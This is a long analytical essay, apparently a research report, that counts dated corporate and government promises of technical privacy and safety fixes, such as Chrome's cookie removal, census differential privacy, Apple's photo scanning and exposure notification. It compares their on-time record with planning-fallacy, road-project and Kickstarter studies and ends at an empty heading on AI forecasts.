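A trial that removes cookies from only some sites or users can overstate how much revenue sites would lose if cookies were removed everywhere, because advertisers can move their spending to where cookies still work. Suppose an advertiser spends £100 a week, divided equally between two news sites. If only the first site loses its cookies, the advertiser may move £35 to the second, where it can still recognise likely customers. The first site's revenue then falls by 70 per cent, to £15. If both sites lose their cookies, the advertiser has no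 reason to favour either one. It might cut its total spending to £80 and give each site £40, a fall of 20 per cent. The same problem affects the CMA's comparison of Chrome with Safari and Firefox, since advertisers who found Safari's users less valuable could spend the money on Chrome's.

Trials of the replacement tools may also have understated how well the tools could work, because many advertising companies had not yet rebuilt their systems to bid in the new auctions. The CMA's finding that publishers earned much less with the new tools than with cookies therefore applies to a market where few companies used the tools. Google may have been right that wider adoption would improve the results, but it cancelled the removal of cookies that would have tested this.

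The trials therefore do not show whether the replacements failed to satisfy publishers because the tools were poor or because hardly anyone had a reason to use them.

### Who used the tools

To measure adoption, Grib and colleagues sent an automated browser to the 10,000 most popular websites every week from 23 June 2025 to 5 January 2026. The browser recorded which cookies each site set and which of Google's tools it used. It visited once without touching the consent banner, then looked for buttons to accept or refuse tracking and visited again. Most of the adoption figures describe visits after the browser accepted tracking, which it managed to do on 3,200 to 3,800 sites a week.

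In the last week, about 21 per cent of these sites used Attribution Reporting and 17 per cent used Topics. Protected Audience had fallen from about 8 per cent in June to nearly zero by early August, more than two months before Google announced its retirement. Google had approved 265 organisations to use the restricted tools, but only 50 outside companies used any Privacy Sandbox tool in the first week, and 41 in the last. Grib and colleagues kept measuring until July 2026 and found little further change.

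They conclude that companies had abandoned most of the tools before Google did. That is true of the months they observed, but they first visited the websites almost a year after Google had dropped its plan to remove the cookies. Earlier studies they cite had found Topics on 30 to 40 per cent of websites during testing and Protected Audience on up to 25 per cent. Companies had been willing to experiment while they expected to lose their cookies. The later figures show how few continued when they had a choice, but we can't infer from them how many would have used the tools if Google had kept to its plan.

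The same study better tests what a firm rule can do, because Grib and colleagues repeated their visits with Firefox, which keeps third-party cookies separate for each site by default. In Chrome, outside companies set ordinary cookies on about 70 per cent of sites and partitioned cookies on about 40 per cent, both slightly below the overall figures. In Firefox, they set partitioned cookies on about 70 per cent of sites and almost no ordinary ones. The companies kept using cookies even when the browser prevented them from connecting visits to different sites.

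This suggests that many services can operate with partitioned cookies, although it doesn't show how much advertising income they lose. It also suggests that the main obstacle in Chrome was that using them remained optional. Google's behaviour supports this, since one of its advertising domains set ordinary cookies on about 55 per cent of sites and partitioned ones on about 12 per cent.

The study's browser ran from a European server, recognised consent buttons in only five languages, and may have received different pages from sites that detected it was automated. These limits are unlikely to explain such a large difference between two browsers visiting the same sites. Even on sites where the automated browser managed to refuse consent, outside companies set long-lasting cookies more than 40 per cent of the time.

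### Federated learning in hospitals

Attacks on federated learning usually start from the update that a phone or hospital sends to the server. An attacker who has the model can invent some training data, calculate the update it would produce, and compare that with the real one. The attacker then adjusts the invented data until the two updates agree, which may recover something close to the original data. This gets harder as an update combines more examples. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so the attacker doesn't have one to match.

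Gboard now has defences of this kind, and evidence from live use indicates that its suggestions remain good. Hospitals should have even more to gain from federated learning, because privacy law often prevents them from pooling patients' records. Yet few seem to have moved beyond experiments. *Federated machine learning in healthcare* (Teo, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 612 studies and classed 5.2 per cent, about 32, as real-life applications. *Federated learning in healthcare* (Pitsik, Shishkin and colleagues, 2026) found 25 real deployments among 772 studies, or 3.2 per cent. The two reviews chose their studies differently, so the lower figure does not mean that use has declined.

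Both percentages describe published research, and most medical AI research probably never reaches patients. A hospital may also use federated learning without publishing a paper about it. To show that federated learning has an unusual problem reaching patients, someone would need to compare it with ordinary machine learning in the same hospitals. The reviews do establish that most claims about its benefits in medicine come from simulations, in which researchers typically divide a dataset into parts and treat each part as a different hospital's data.

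*Advancing breast, lung and prostate cancer research with federated learning* (Ankolekar, Boie and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at 25 cancer studies. Eighteen used public data, which researchers could have pooled without any privacy technology. Only five named the method they used to protect the updates or the finished model. The others may have relied on keeping the raw data in place, which Google's engineers had already acknowledged was not enough.

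Ankolekar and colleagues also report that federated learning did better than conventional training on pooled data in 15 of the 25 studies. This is surprisingly good, because a model trained on pooled data has the same information and fewer technical constraints, so it should usually do at least as well. Some of the studies compared their models with results from other papers or with models from a single hospital, which are easier to beat. Pitsik and colleagues report more believable results for the real deployments, which generally performed almost as well as conventional training.

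If so, the method works where hospitals manage to install it. Pitsik and colleagues blame the shortage of deployments mainly on infrastructure and organisation. Hospitals record the same condition in different ways, some of their data lack labels, and each hospital needs staff and computers to take part. The researchers also list unvalidated privacy protections among the common problems. Google avoided most of this with Gboard, because a phone can join a training round without a committee's approval.

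### Measuring the harm itself

These studies measure leaks, income and adoption, which are easier to observe than the harms that led people to want the fixes. For the census, the recorded harm was already close to zero. IPUMS notes that there is no documented case of an outsider revealing the identity of a respondent to the census or the American Community Survey. The review *Anonymization* identifies only one successful attack of the bureau's type on real published statistics, the bureau's own. The absence of documented cases is only modest reassurance, because victims might never find out, but it means that a count of known breaches could not show an improvement after 2020.

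The bureau may also have protected people from a risk that few of them worried about. Ruggles and Magnuson (2023), in *It's None of Their Damn Business*, examined 230 articles about census privacy in four major American newspapers, going back to 1881. Only five mentioned a risk that outsiders would obtain people's answers. Most were about the government's own intrusion into private life. Differential privacy limits what the public can learn from the tables, but the bureau still holds everyone's answers, and adding noise to the tables would not have prevented officials from using those answers against Japanese Americans. Newspaper articles are an imperfect guide to public opinion, and people can be at risk from an attack they have never heard of. Still, if the bureau wanted to make people more willing to answer, differential privacy did not address the main concern in these articles, which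 was government intrusion.

The harm from cookies is easier to see but still hard to measure. Tracking continues in Chrome. Firefox's results are more encouraging, but companies can also use fingerprinting, which recognises a browser by its combination of settings and features. Counting cookies would miss a company that had switched to fingerprinting.

Whether federated learning protected the privacy of Gboard's users depends on what Google would have done without it. If Google would have collected people's messages on its servers, federated learning prevented a serious intrusion. If Google would have trained the keyboard only on public text, federated learning gave people better suggestions but added a small new risk. Google's tests only compared one model with another, so they don't show which it would have done.

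## A count of dated promises

Three programmes are too few to estimate a base rate, even though the census alone had five deadlines. Other companies have promised technical fixes for spam, hate speech, abuse images, insecure messages and the spread of COVID-19, and several gave dates. Adding these dated promises to the earlier ones gives 21, of which 19 have fallen due. The companies and agencies kept four of those on time.

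This is a small, hand-picked sample of well-documented cases, most of them about privacy. The percentages are therefore only weak evidence about other promises that companies have made.

### Spam and hate speech

In January 2004 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told an audience in Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." CBS News' *Gates: Spam To Be Canned By 2006* describes the three methods he had in mind. The sender could solve a puzzle that only humans can. The sender's computer could do a calculation that is easy for one message but impractical for millions. Or the sender could risk a small payment, which the recipient would collect if the message was unwanted. Gates expected payment to win in the long run.

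Under the second method, if each calculation took ten seconds, someone sending 20 emails a day would use 200 seconds of computer time, while a spammer sending ten million would need more than three years. But the method works only if recipients' mail systems reject messages that arrive without the calculation, and Microsoft did not run most of the world's mail systems.

When the two years were up, a security executive quoted in CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* said the prediction had not come true. *Bill Gates' Spam Solution Prediction Rings Hollow* (Prince, 2009) reported that spam was still a nuisance three years later. It is still doubtful whether the promise failed, because a Microsoft spokesman gave a weaker version of it at the time, telling Datamation in *Gates Predicts Death of Spam* that spam would fall to a manageable level and become "almost an afterthought". For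 some people it did. The blog post *Bill Gates was right about spam* (2008) reported that Google's Gmail had caught 19,326 spam messages in 30 days without a mistake. However, that was one person's inbox two years after the deadline, and a competitor of Microsoft had fixed it by filtering.

The Times of Israel's *Zuckerberg: Facebook will predict hate speech content within the next decade* reports that in April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told US senators he was optimistic about having artificial intelligence (AI) tools that could handle the nuances of hate speech "over a five- to 10-year period". The two main difficulties named in Scientific American's *Can AI Really Solve Facebook's Problems?* are defining hate speech and training software to recognise it in many languages. Better software helps with the second, but people still have to agree on a definition. The fair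 deadline is April 2028, the end of Zuckerberg's range, so this promise is pending.

### Facebook's research data

In July 2018 Facebook promised to give academics data on the links its users saw and shared, to help them study misinformation. King and Persily, the political scientists who designed the partnership, write in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they had expected the work to take about two months, but it took twenty. The project's funders threatened to leave unless Facebook delivered by 30 September 2019 (Poynter, 2019). Facebook released a limited dataset that autumn and the full one, covering 38 million links, in February 2020 (Nayak, 2020, *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research on social media’s impact*).

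Most of the delay had little to do with mathematics. King and Persily spent much of the time negotiating with Facebook, which had just paid a $5 billion fine over an earlier privacy scandal and was now very cautious about what the law allowed. They thought combining the figures for each link, vetting the researchers and auditing their work would give enough protection. Facebook's lawyers would accept differential privacy, so King and Persily agreed to it, calling it "a technological solution to a political problem". They then had to develop new statistical methods, because the added noise biases the usual ones.

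The data also turned out to have a serious fault. Researchers who had just published a study based on them recount, in *Addendum to: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, that Facebook announced in September 2021 that it had accidentally left out about half of its US users, those with no detectable political leaning. The noise had nothing to do with it. When the researchers repeated their analysis with corrected data, their results hardly changed, but for three and a half years after the project began nobody outside Facebook could have known that. (Facebook's first date is doubtful too, since the two months were the academics' expectation and not a public pledge. The data missed the funders' later deadline as well.)

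### Abuse images and private messages

Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (August 2021) said that several features were "coming later this year". One was the photo-scanning system that critics persuaded Apple to abandon. Before uploading a photo to Apple's iCloud storage, the phone would reduce it to a short code that stayed the same if someone cropped the picture slightly or removed its colour. The phone would compare this code with those of known abuse images and attach the encrypted result to the upload. Apple could read the results only after an account passed a certain number of matches. The company estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

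A month later Apple postponed the system to make improvements, according to Engadget's *Apple is delaying its child safety features*. Apple's website still promised the scanning for "later this year" until 10 December, according to IAPP's *Apple removes CSAM references from its website* (2021). Apple cancelled the system in December 2022 and told reporters, in a statement that Gizmodo reproduced, that it could protect children without companies combing through personal data. In July 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit over abuse images allegedly circulating on iCloud and said that protecting children was a job for lawmakers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026).

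A second feature from the same announcement arrived on time and attracted far less attention. Software on a child's phone blurs sexually explicit pictures in the Messages app and warns the child about them. Apple released it in December 2021 and said a year later that it was investing more in it. The announcement also covered guidance in Siri and Search on how to report abuse. This count leaves that out because it is closer to a help page than to an engineered remedy, so the count may understate Apple's successes by one.

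Facebook's promise to encrypt messages is harder to date. With end-to-end encryption, only the devices in a conversation can decrypt its messages, so the company that carries them cannot read them. In March 2019, Zuckerberg made this a principle for the company's services in *A Privacy-Focused Vision for Social Networking*, and 9to5Mac quotes him as planning the changes "over the next few years". The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, later mentioned 2022 "at the earliest". The first statement that can serve as a deadline came in November 2021, when Meta's head of safety said that the company did not plan to finish making encryption the default on all its messaging services until "sometime in 2023" (ITPro, *Meta delays product-wide end-to-end encryption rollout until 2023*).

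Meta nearly met its deadline for default end-to-end encryption on Messenger, starting the rollout on time but finishing it late. In August 2023, it was still aiming for the end of the year, according to IAPP's *Facebook Messenger expands encryption trials* (2023). In *Launching Default End-to-End Encryption on Messenger*, Crisan (2023) announced that December that the rollout had begun, but said it would take "a number of months" to reach more than a billion users.

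Meta never made end-to-end encryption the default on Instagram. It had said that Instagram's encryption would follow "shortly after" Messenger's, according to the blog post *End-to-End Security for Facebook Messenger* (2023), but it left encryption as an option that users had to choose, and then removed the option. Gioino (2026), in *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted*, reported the decision to remove it in March, and CADE's *Instagram ended support for encrypted chats in May 2026* confirms that the removal took effect on 8 May.

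### Exposure notification

Apple and Google's joint contact-tracing system has the best record. On 10 April 2020, Apple announced that the two companies would release tools in May for health authorities to build contact-tracing apps with (Apple, 2020). They released the tools on 20 May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple and Google launch COVID-19 contact tracing technology* (2020).

Phones running such an app exchange random codes over Bluetooth when they are close together. If Maya tests positive and agrees to report it, the app alerts phones that spent long enough near hers, which in Canada's version meant at least 15 minutes within two metres. Neither the government nor the other users learn her name or where she has been.

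*Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the app prevented about a million infections in its first year, with a plausible range of 450,000 to 1.4 million, and about 9,600 deaths. The range is wide because nobody knows how carefully people isolated after an alert. A change to the app's settings in October 2020 served as an accidental experiment, and its results support the estimate. The app began sending 2.9 times as many alerts per case, and the estimated share of infections prevented rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Some of the researchers worked for the agency responsible for the app.

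Canada got much less from a similar app. Sun, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app*, estimate that it prevented between 6,284 and 10,894 infections in six provinces over four and a half months, equal to 1.6 to 2.9 per cent of recorded cases. The lower figure starts with 70,170 alerts. If 5 per cent of the people alerted were infected, the alerts came in time to prevent half of the infections they would pass on, and isolation was 45 per cent effective, then

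70,170 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.45 ≈ 790

The model then multiplies by the number of later infections in each chain of transmission, which must average about eight to give 6,284. Most of the estimated benefit depends on how long those chains would have been. Only 17 per cent of Canadians had downloaded the app, compared with 31 per cent in the UK, and it could send an alert only if both the infected person and their contact had it.

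The US contact-tracing systems shut down on 11 May 2023, a date that California's health department says was chosen to match the end of the national emergency. Their shutdown is hard to compare with the retirement of Google's cookie replacements, because the systems were meant for an emergency, whereas online tracking continues.

### The record in one table

A question mark means a reasonable person could reach the opposite verdict. "Unclear" means there is too little evidence for a verdict, and a dash means the promised fix never arrived.

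| Promise | Made | Due | Shipped on time? | Worked? | Lasted? | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redistricting data with differential privacy | 2018 | April 2021 | No | Yes | No | Census Bureau; Abowd and colleagues; Department of Commerce |
| Main census demographic file | 2022 or earlier | 2022 (tentative) | No | Yes | No | Census Bureau; Abowd and colleagues; Department of Commerce |
| Census detailed file A | 2022 | August 2023 | No | Unclear | No | Census Bureau; Department of Commerce |
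| Census detailed file B | May 2023 | September 2024 | Yes | Unclear | No | Census Bureau; Department of Commerce |
| Census supplemental file | May 2023 | September 2024 | No (reduced) | No? | No | Census Bureau; Department of Commerce |
| Differential privacy in the 2030 census | 2025 | April 2031 | Pending | Pending | Pending | Census Bureau; Department of Commerce |
| Advertisers to honour Do Not Track | February 2012 | End of 2012 | No | — | — | The advertising alliance's 2012 pledge |
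| Removal of third-party cookies from Chrome | January 2020 | January 2022 (conditional) | No | — | — | Chromium Blog; Chavez |
| Main replacements for cookies | June 2021 | Late 2022 | No | No | No | Goel; Grib and colleagues; Chavez |
| IP Protection in Chrome | April 2025 | September 2025 | No | — | — | Chavez |
| Apple's tracking prompt | June 2020 | Autumn 2020 | No | Yes? | Yes | Apple's announcements |
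| Privacy guarantee for Gboard's older models | June 2023 | End of 2023 | No? | Yes | Yes | *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*; Xu and Zhang |
| Secure aggregation in more Gboard models | June 2023 | End of 2023 | Yes? | Yes? | Unclear | *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*; Xu and Zhang |
| An end to spam | January 2004 | January 2006 | No? | — | — | CBS News; CRN; Datamation |
| AI that understands hate speech | April 2018 | April 2028 | Pending | Pending | Pending | The Times of Israel |
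| Facebook's research data | July 2018 | About September 2018? | No | No? | Unclear | King and Persily; Nayak; *Addendum to* |
| Apple's photo scanning | August 2021 | End of 2021 | No | — | — | Apple; Gizmodo |
| Apple's warnings in Messages | August 2021 | End of 2021 | Yes | Unclear | Yes? | Apple; Gizmodo |
| Default encryption on Messenger | November 2021 | End of 2023 | No? | Yes? | Yes? | ITPro; Crisan |
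| Default encryption on Instagram | November 2021 | End of 2023 | No | — | — | ITPro; CADE |
| Exposure notification tools | April 2020 | May 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Apple; SiliconANGLE; Kendall and colleagues; CDPH |

The table omits Google's first public trial of a cookie replacement, which opened on time in 2020, because a trial is not yet a fix. Gboard's older models get "No?" because Google confirmed only in July 2025 that it had replaced them all. Apple's tracking prompt gets "Yes?" because apps now have to ask permission, which was the stated aim. That verdict doesn't mean tracking has stopped. Messenger gets "Yes?" in the last column because Meta's 2026 reversal concerned Instagram, though Messenger's encryption is less than three years old.

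### Shares, estimates and intervals

Of the 19 promises that have fallen due, 13 eventually produced something people could use, and six did not. The last two tests apply only to those 13, minus the unclear cases:

| Test | Passed | Share | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped by the first date | 4 of 19 | 21% | 24% | 10–40% |
| Worked, once delivered | 7 of 10 | 70% | 67% | 44–86% |
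| Lasted, once delivered | 5 of 11 | 45% | 46% | 25–68% |

The estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of passes and n the number of cases. This is the same as adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to the record. For the first test it gives (4 + 1)/(19 + 2), or 24 per cent. The adjustment is small here but matters more in tiny samples. Someone who had seen only two promises, both broken, might conclude from the raw share that nobody ever keeps one, while the formula gives 25 per cent.

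The formula comes from assuming, before looking at any cases, that every rate between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely. After k passes in n cases, the plausibility of a rate p is proportional to

p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

This is a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, and the estimate is its mean. With four passes in 19, a true rate of 20 per cent is about 30 times as plausible as one of 50 per cent. Under the assumptions, the underlying rate of on-time delivery has a 90 per cent chance of lying between 10 and 40 per cent, the interval left after cutting 5 per cent of the distribution off each end.

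But the interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats the promises as independent draws from one population. The five census files came from the same staff, on the same budget, during the same pandemic, so they provide less information than five unrelated promises would. The interval also doesn't account for how the cases entered the sample.

The 70 per cent for "worked" is the least reliable figure. Five of the ten verdicts behind it are doubtful, and changing them could move the share as low as 40 per cent or as high as 90 per cent. Much of the favourable evidence comes from the organisations that built the fixes, including the Census Bureau, Google and Meta. The figure also leaves out the six fixes that never arrived. If they count as failures, the share that worked falls to 7 of 16, or 44 per cent, and the share that lasted falls to 5 of 17, or 29 per cent.

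Only exposure notification passed all three tests, and only if a system that closed with the emergency counts as having lasted.

### Changing the rules

The result for on-time delivery could depend on choices made in the count, so here it is under other rules:

| Rule | Kept | Share | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every first deadline, as above | 4 of 19 | 21% | 24% | 10–40% |
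| Without conditional or tentative promises | 4 of 17 | 24% | 26% | 12–44% |
| All doubtful cases count as kept | 7 of 19 | 37% | 38% | 22–56% |
| All doubtful cases count as broken | 3 of 19 | 16% | 19% | 7–34% |
| Each programme once; it must meet every deadline | 1 of 10 | 10% | 17% | 3–36% |
| Each programme once; one deadline is enough | 4 of 10 | 40% | 42% | 20–65% |

The ten programmes are the 2020 census, the Privacy Sandbox, Do Not Track, Apple's tracking prompt, Gboard, spam, Facebook's data, Apple's child safety features, Meta's encryption and exposure notification. The last two rows are deliberately extreme. Crediting each programme with the fraction of its deadlines that it met, such as one-fifth for the census, gives an average of 22 per cent, close to the original share. Leaving out Facebook's data because its date is uncertain also gives 22 per cent.

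The share stays below half under every rule, though under the two most generous the true rate could be higher than half. The result for "lasted" is much less stable, because a single Commerce Department order accounts for five of the six failures. Counting each programme once raises the share that lasted from 5 of 11 to 5 of 7, or 71 per cent, so the table does not support a general claim that technical fixes tend to be short-lived.

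None of these counts includes the two pending promises. If both fail, the share kept will be 4 of 21, or 19 per cent. If both succeed, it will be 6 of 21, or 29 per cent. The promise for the 2030 census will almost certainly fail under the noise ban, but it stays pending because the count should include only known outcomes.

Leaving out pending cases probably makes the record look slightly better than it is, because promises with distant deadlines stay pending longest, and in this sample they did worst. Six promises are known to have been made at least eighteen months before their deadlines: the redistricting data, the removal of cookies, the main cookie replacements, the end of spam, encryption on Messenger, and encryption on Instagram. None of these was kept on time. Of the other 13, four were kept, with lead times ranging from seven weeks for exposure notification to sixteen months for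 detailed census file B. Short-range promises are weak evidence of how well a company can predict the hard part.

### Cases the count misses

Famous failures are easier to find than ordinary successes, which lowers the share of promises counted as kept. Journalists returned to Gates's prediction in 2006 and 2009 because it had failed. Apple's photo scanning attracted critics, lawsuits and years of coverage, while the Messages feature from the same announcement is easy to miss even for someone looking for it.

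Some successes also become so ordinary that people stop thinking of them as fixes, which again lowers the share. For example, anyone running a café's wi-fi could once read much of what customers sent and received in their browsers. Most websites now encrypt their connections, and few users think about it. The table has no row for this change because nobody with control over the whole web promised to encrypt it by a certain date. Browser makers and the organisations that issue security certificates did set dates for particular steps, and a fuller count would include them.

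Companies that say nothing until a product is ready, as Apple did with Safari's full cookie block, have the same effect.

Leaving out vague promises mostly biases the count the other way, making the record look better than it is. A promise to deliver "soon" or "over the next few years" cannot be late, and a company is more likely to speak that way when it is unsure of delivering. If the vaguest promises had come with dates, their makers would probably have missed many of them. But the count also leaves out at least one vague promise that was kept. Apple and Google promised to build exposure notification into their operating systems "in the coming months", and had done so by September 2020, according to PhoneArena's *COVID-19 exposure alerts system shuts down in the majority of U.S. states*.

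Undated hopes that quietly disappear, like Google's for ranking photos, are probably the most common failures and the hardest to find.

The net effect of these biases cannot be calculated, but on-time delivery would be the usual outcome only if the search missed at least twelve more successes than failures. If it missed ten promises that companies kept on time and none that they broke, the share kept would be 14 of 29, or 48 per cent.

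## Large-sample studies of schedules and technology forecasts

The low rate of about one deadline met in five comes from a small sample. Researchers have measured lateness in much larger samples of roads, student work and crowdfunded products, and in nearly all of them people finished less than half of the work on time. By contrast, forecasters have lately underestimated what AI will be able to do.

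### The planning fallacy

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) used the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, even when they know that their earlier projects ran late. They blamed the inside view, in which planners focus on the details of the current project rather than the record of similar ones. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If ten such problems each have an independent 5 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Planners who add some slack rarely add enough, because they start from their original estimate and stay close to it.

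In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students finishing their honours theses when they would hand them in. They also asked for the dates if everything went as well as it possibly could and as badly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

| Forecast | Average days predicted | Average days taken | Students who finished in time |
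|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

Half the students missed even their worst-case date. The averages also understate the delays, because they leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later. But students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Predicted dates can therefore help to rank projects by how long they will take, even when the dates are far too early.

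The students seem to have believed their own forecasts. In a second study, which covered tasks for the coming week, students were on average 74 per cent sure they would finish their academic work when they predicted, but they did so 37 per cent of the time. Telling some of them that researchers would check their accuracy made no difference. When students in a third study thought aloud while predicting, about 71 per cent of their thoughts were plans for finishing the work and 3 per cent were about what might go wrong.

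A fourth study tested whether recalling past work makes forecasts more accurate. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a one-hour computer assignment, due in one or two weeks, and asked them to predict when they would finish. In the group that only made a prediction, 29 per cent finished by the time they had predicted. In a second group, which first recalled when they usually finished such work, 38 per cent did. In a third group, which also described how this assignment could end up taking as long as usual, 60 per cent did. The third group's forecasts were not too early on average, but they still missed by an average of 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 in the first group, because more of them were too late. Similarly, a base rate can correct the bias in a set of forecasts without identifying which projects will be late.

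People meet deadlines that someone else enforces more often than they meet their own predictions. Of the students in the second study who had such a deadline, 81 per cent met it, but only 39 per cent met their own prediction. Google's date for removing cookies was public, but Google could move it without penalty, so it was more like a student's prediction than a lecturer's deadline.

### Reference class forecasting

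Kahneman and Tversky suggested asking how long similar projects usually last. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the first practical use of this idea, which was to forecast the cost of large transport projects. Britain's transport department has used the method since 2004. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016) also applies it to schedules, using records of 25 roads.

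Suppose Hong Kong's Highways Department expects a new road to take 60 months from the government's first broad approval. A forecaster first chooses a reference class, here the department's own recent large roads. She then finds the distribution of outcomes by ranking those roads by how far each overran its schedule. Half overran by no more than 26 per cent, and four-fifths by no more than 75 per cent.

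Next she places the new road in that distribution. If she has no reason to think it unusual, her central forecast is about 76 months (60 × 1.26). If the department wants an 80 per cent chance of meeting its deadline, it should announce 105 months (60 × 1.75).

The last step is to adjust for what is special about the case. Suppose an engineer points out that the ground is easy to dig and expects an overrun of only 5 per cent. How far to move the forecast towards his figure depends on how accurate such judgements usually are. Kahneman and Tversky propose estimating how often the expert could correctly say which of two projects will turn out better. If he would be right 65 per cent of the time, his figure gets a weight of 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.3, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The forecast moves three-tenths of the way from 26 per cent to 5 per cent, which gives an overrun of about 20 per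 cent, or 72 months in total.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues warn that this last step can let optimism back in, and recommend it only where the evidence is strong. They checked their cost figures by leaving out one road at a time and forecasting its cost from the others. The allowance meant to be enough half the time was enough for 9 of the 18 roads, and the one meant to be enough 80 per cent of the time was enough for 14. These results support the arithmetic, but all 18 roads came from the same department, so the check doesn't show how well the method would work on a different kind of project.

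The schedules became more reliable as the work advanced. The median overrun fell from 26 to 8 per cent once a road was funded and ready for contractors to bid. Similarly, in the small count of technical fixes, every promise known to have a lead time of eighteen months or more failed.

### Why the average overrun misleads

The Hong Kong roads overran their first schedules by 58 per cent on average, more than twice the median, because a few very late roads pulled the average up. The example above therefore uses the median, although Kahneman and Tversky's version starts from the class average.

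Computer projects have an even longer tail of overruns. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, at a total cost of $56.5 billion. Most had small cost overruns and a few had enormous ones, following a power law. Schedule overruns followed the same pattern in the part of the sample where they could be examined. In an earlier study the paper cites, 106 software projects at one company took twice as long as planned on average, and the worst overran by nearly 700 per cent.

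If nine of ten projects run 10 per cent late and the tenth runs 700 per cent late, the average delay is 79 per cent, which is far from the delay of any single project. A sample of five of these projects would have an average delay of 148 per cent if it included the tenth project and 10 per cent if it didn't.

In a power law, the share of projects with an overrun greater than x is proportional to x^(−α), at least for large overruns. The smaller α is, the longer the tail, and if α is 1 or less the distribution has no finite average. The next table uses invented figures to compare a power law with a bell curve. The power law has an α of 1.5, the bell curve is centred on an overrun of 20 per cent, and in both, one project in ten more than doubles its budget.

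| Overrun greater than | Bell curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 200% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| 400% | Less than one in a billion | 1.25% |

Under the power law, one project in 80 has a 400 per cent overrun, which a manager who assumed the bell curve would ignore. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that these extreme overruns occur because the parts of a computer system depend on one another, so a fault in one can force changes in many others. Their simulation reproduced the pattern, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove that real overruns happen this way.

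An average delay also leaves out projects that never finish. For example, Google cancelled its plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, so there is no delay to include in the average. For promises like these, it is more useful to estimate the chances that the fix arrives by the stated date, that it arrives within twice the planned time, and that it never arrives.

### Late and missing products on Kickstarter

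Kickstarter is a website where people pay in advance for products that don't exist yet. In *Dynamics of Crowdfunding*, Mollick (2014) examined design and technology projects that had raised their money and promised delivery before July 2012. Of the 381 with a clear outcome, 24.9 per cent delivered on time, and 33 per cent had still not delivered when he checked, though some of those were only slightly overdue.

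Popularity made the delays worse. A project that raised ten times its goal was half as likely to have delivered at any given time as one that just reached it. Founders of the most heavily funded projects blamed manufacturing, shipping, safety certification and design changes. These are ordinary engineering and business problems, and hardly anyone was trying to block the products.

| Work | Cases | On time |
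|---|---|---|
| Student theses | 37 | 30% |
| Students' academic tasks | 97 | 37% |
| Roads in 34 countries | 863 | About 40% |
| Large roads in Hong Kong, from first approval | At most 22 | About 20% |
| Crowdfunded design and technology products | 381 | 25% |
| Technical fixes with dated promises | 19 | 21% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, since a road takes years and a student's essay takes days, but 21 per cent is not unusual among them. A low rate of on-time delivery is therefore weak evidence that social problems are especially hard to fix with technology, because people also finish late when nobody opposes the work.

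Six of the 19 technical fixes, or 32 per cent, never arrived, which is a higher failure rate than Kickstarter projects have. Only 3.6 per cent of Mollick's projects had refunded their backers or stopped answering them. *Delivery Rates on Kickstarter*, Mollick's later survey of 47,188 backers, estimated that about 9 per cent of funded projects never deliver, with a possible range of 5 to 14 per cent. If the true failure rate of technical fixes were 9 per cent, a random sample of 19 would contain six or more failures only about once in 200 tries.

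The sample was not random, and its famous failures may account for much of the gap. Founders on Kickstarter had already taken their customers' money, which gave them a reason to persist. Even so, advertisers resisted Do Not Track and the removal of cookies, and privacy campaigners resisted Apple's photo scanning. If social conflict has a distinctive effect on technical fixes, it probably shows up more in cancellations than in delays.

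### Scoring technology forecasts

Forecasters who have no part in building a technology have less reason to be optimistic about it. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts "good and timely", which required the innovation to have appeared in the twentieth century. That is a poor result for innovations described as very likely, though the panel's judgements of what counted as "good" were quite subjective. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were judged good and timely.

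*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) considered separately whether a predicted event happened and when. Forecasts gathered from experts came true most often, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting timing. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest, but the reason is not clear from the data.

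The technology forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. Students and road builders usually predicted dates that were too early, but technology forecasters as a group do not seem to share that bias.

### AI forecasts that expected too little

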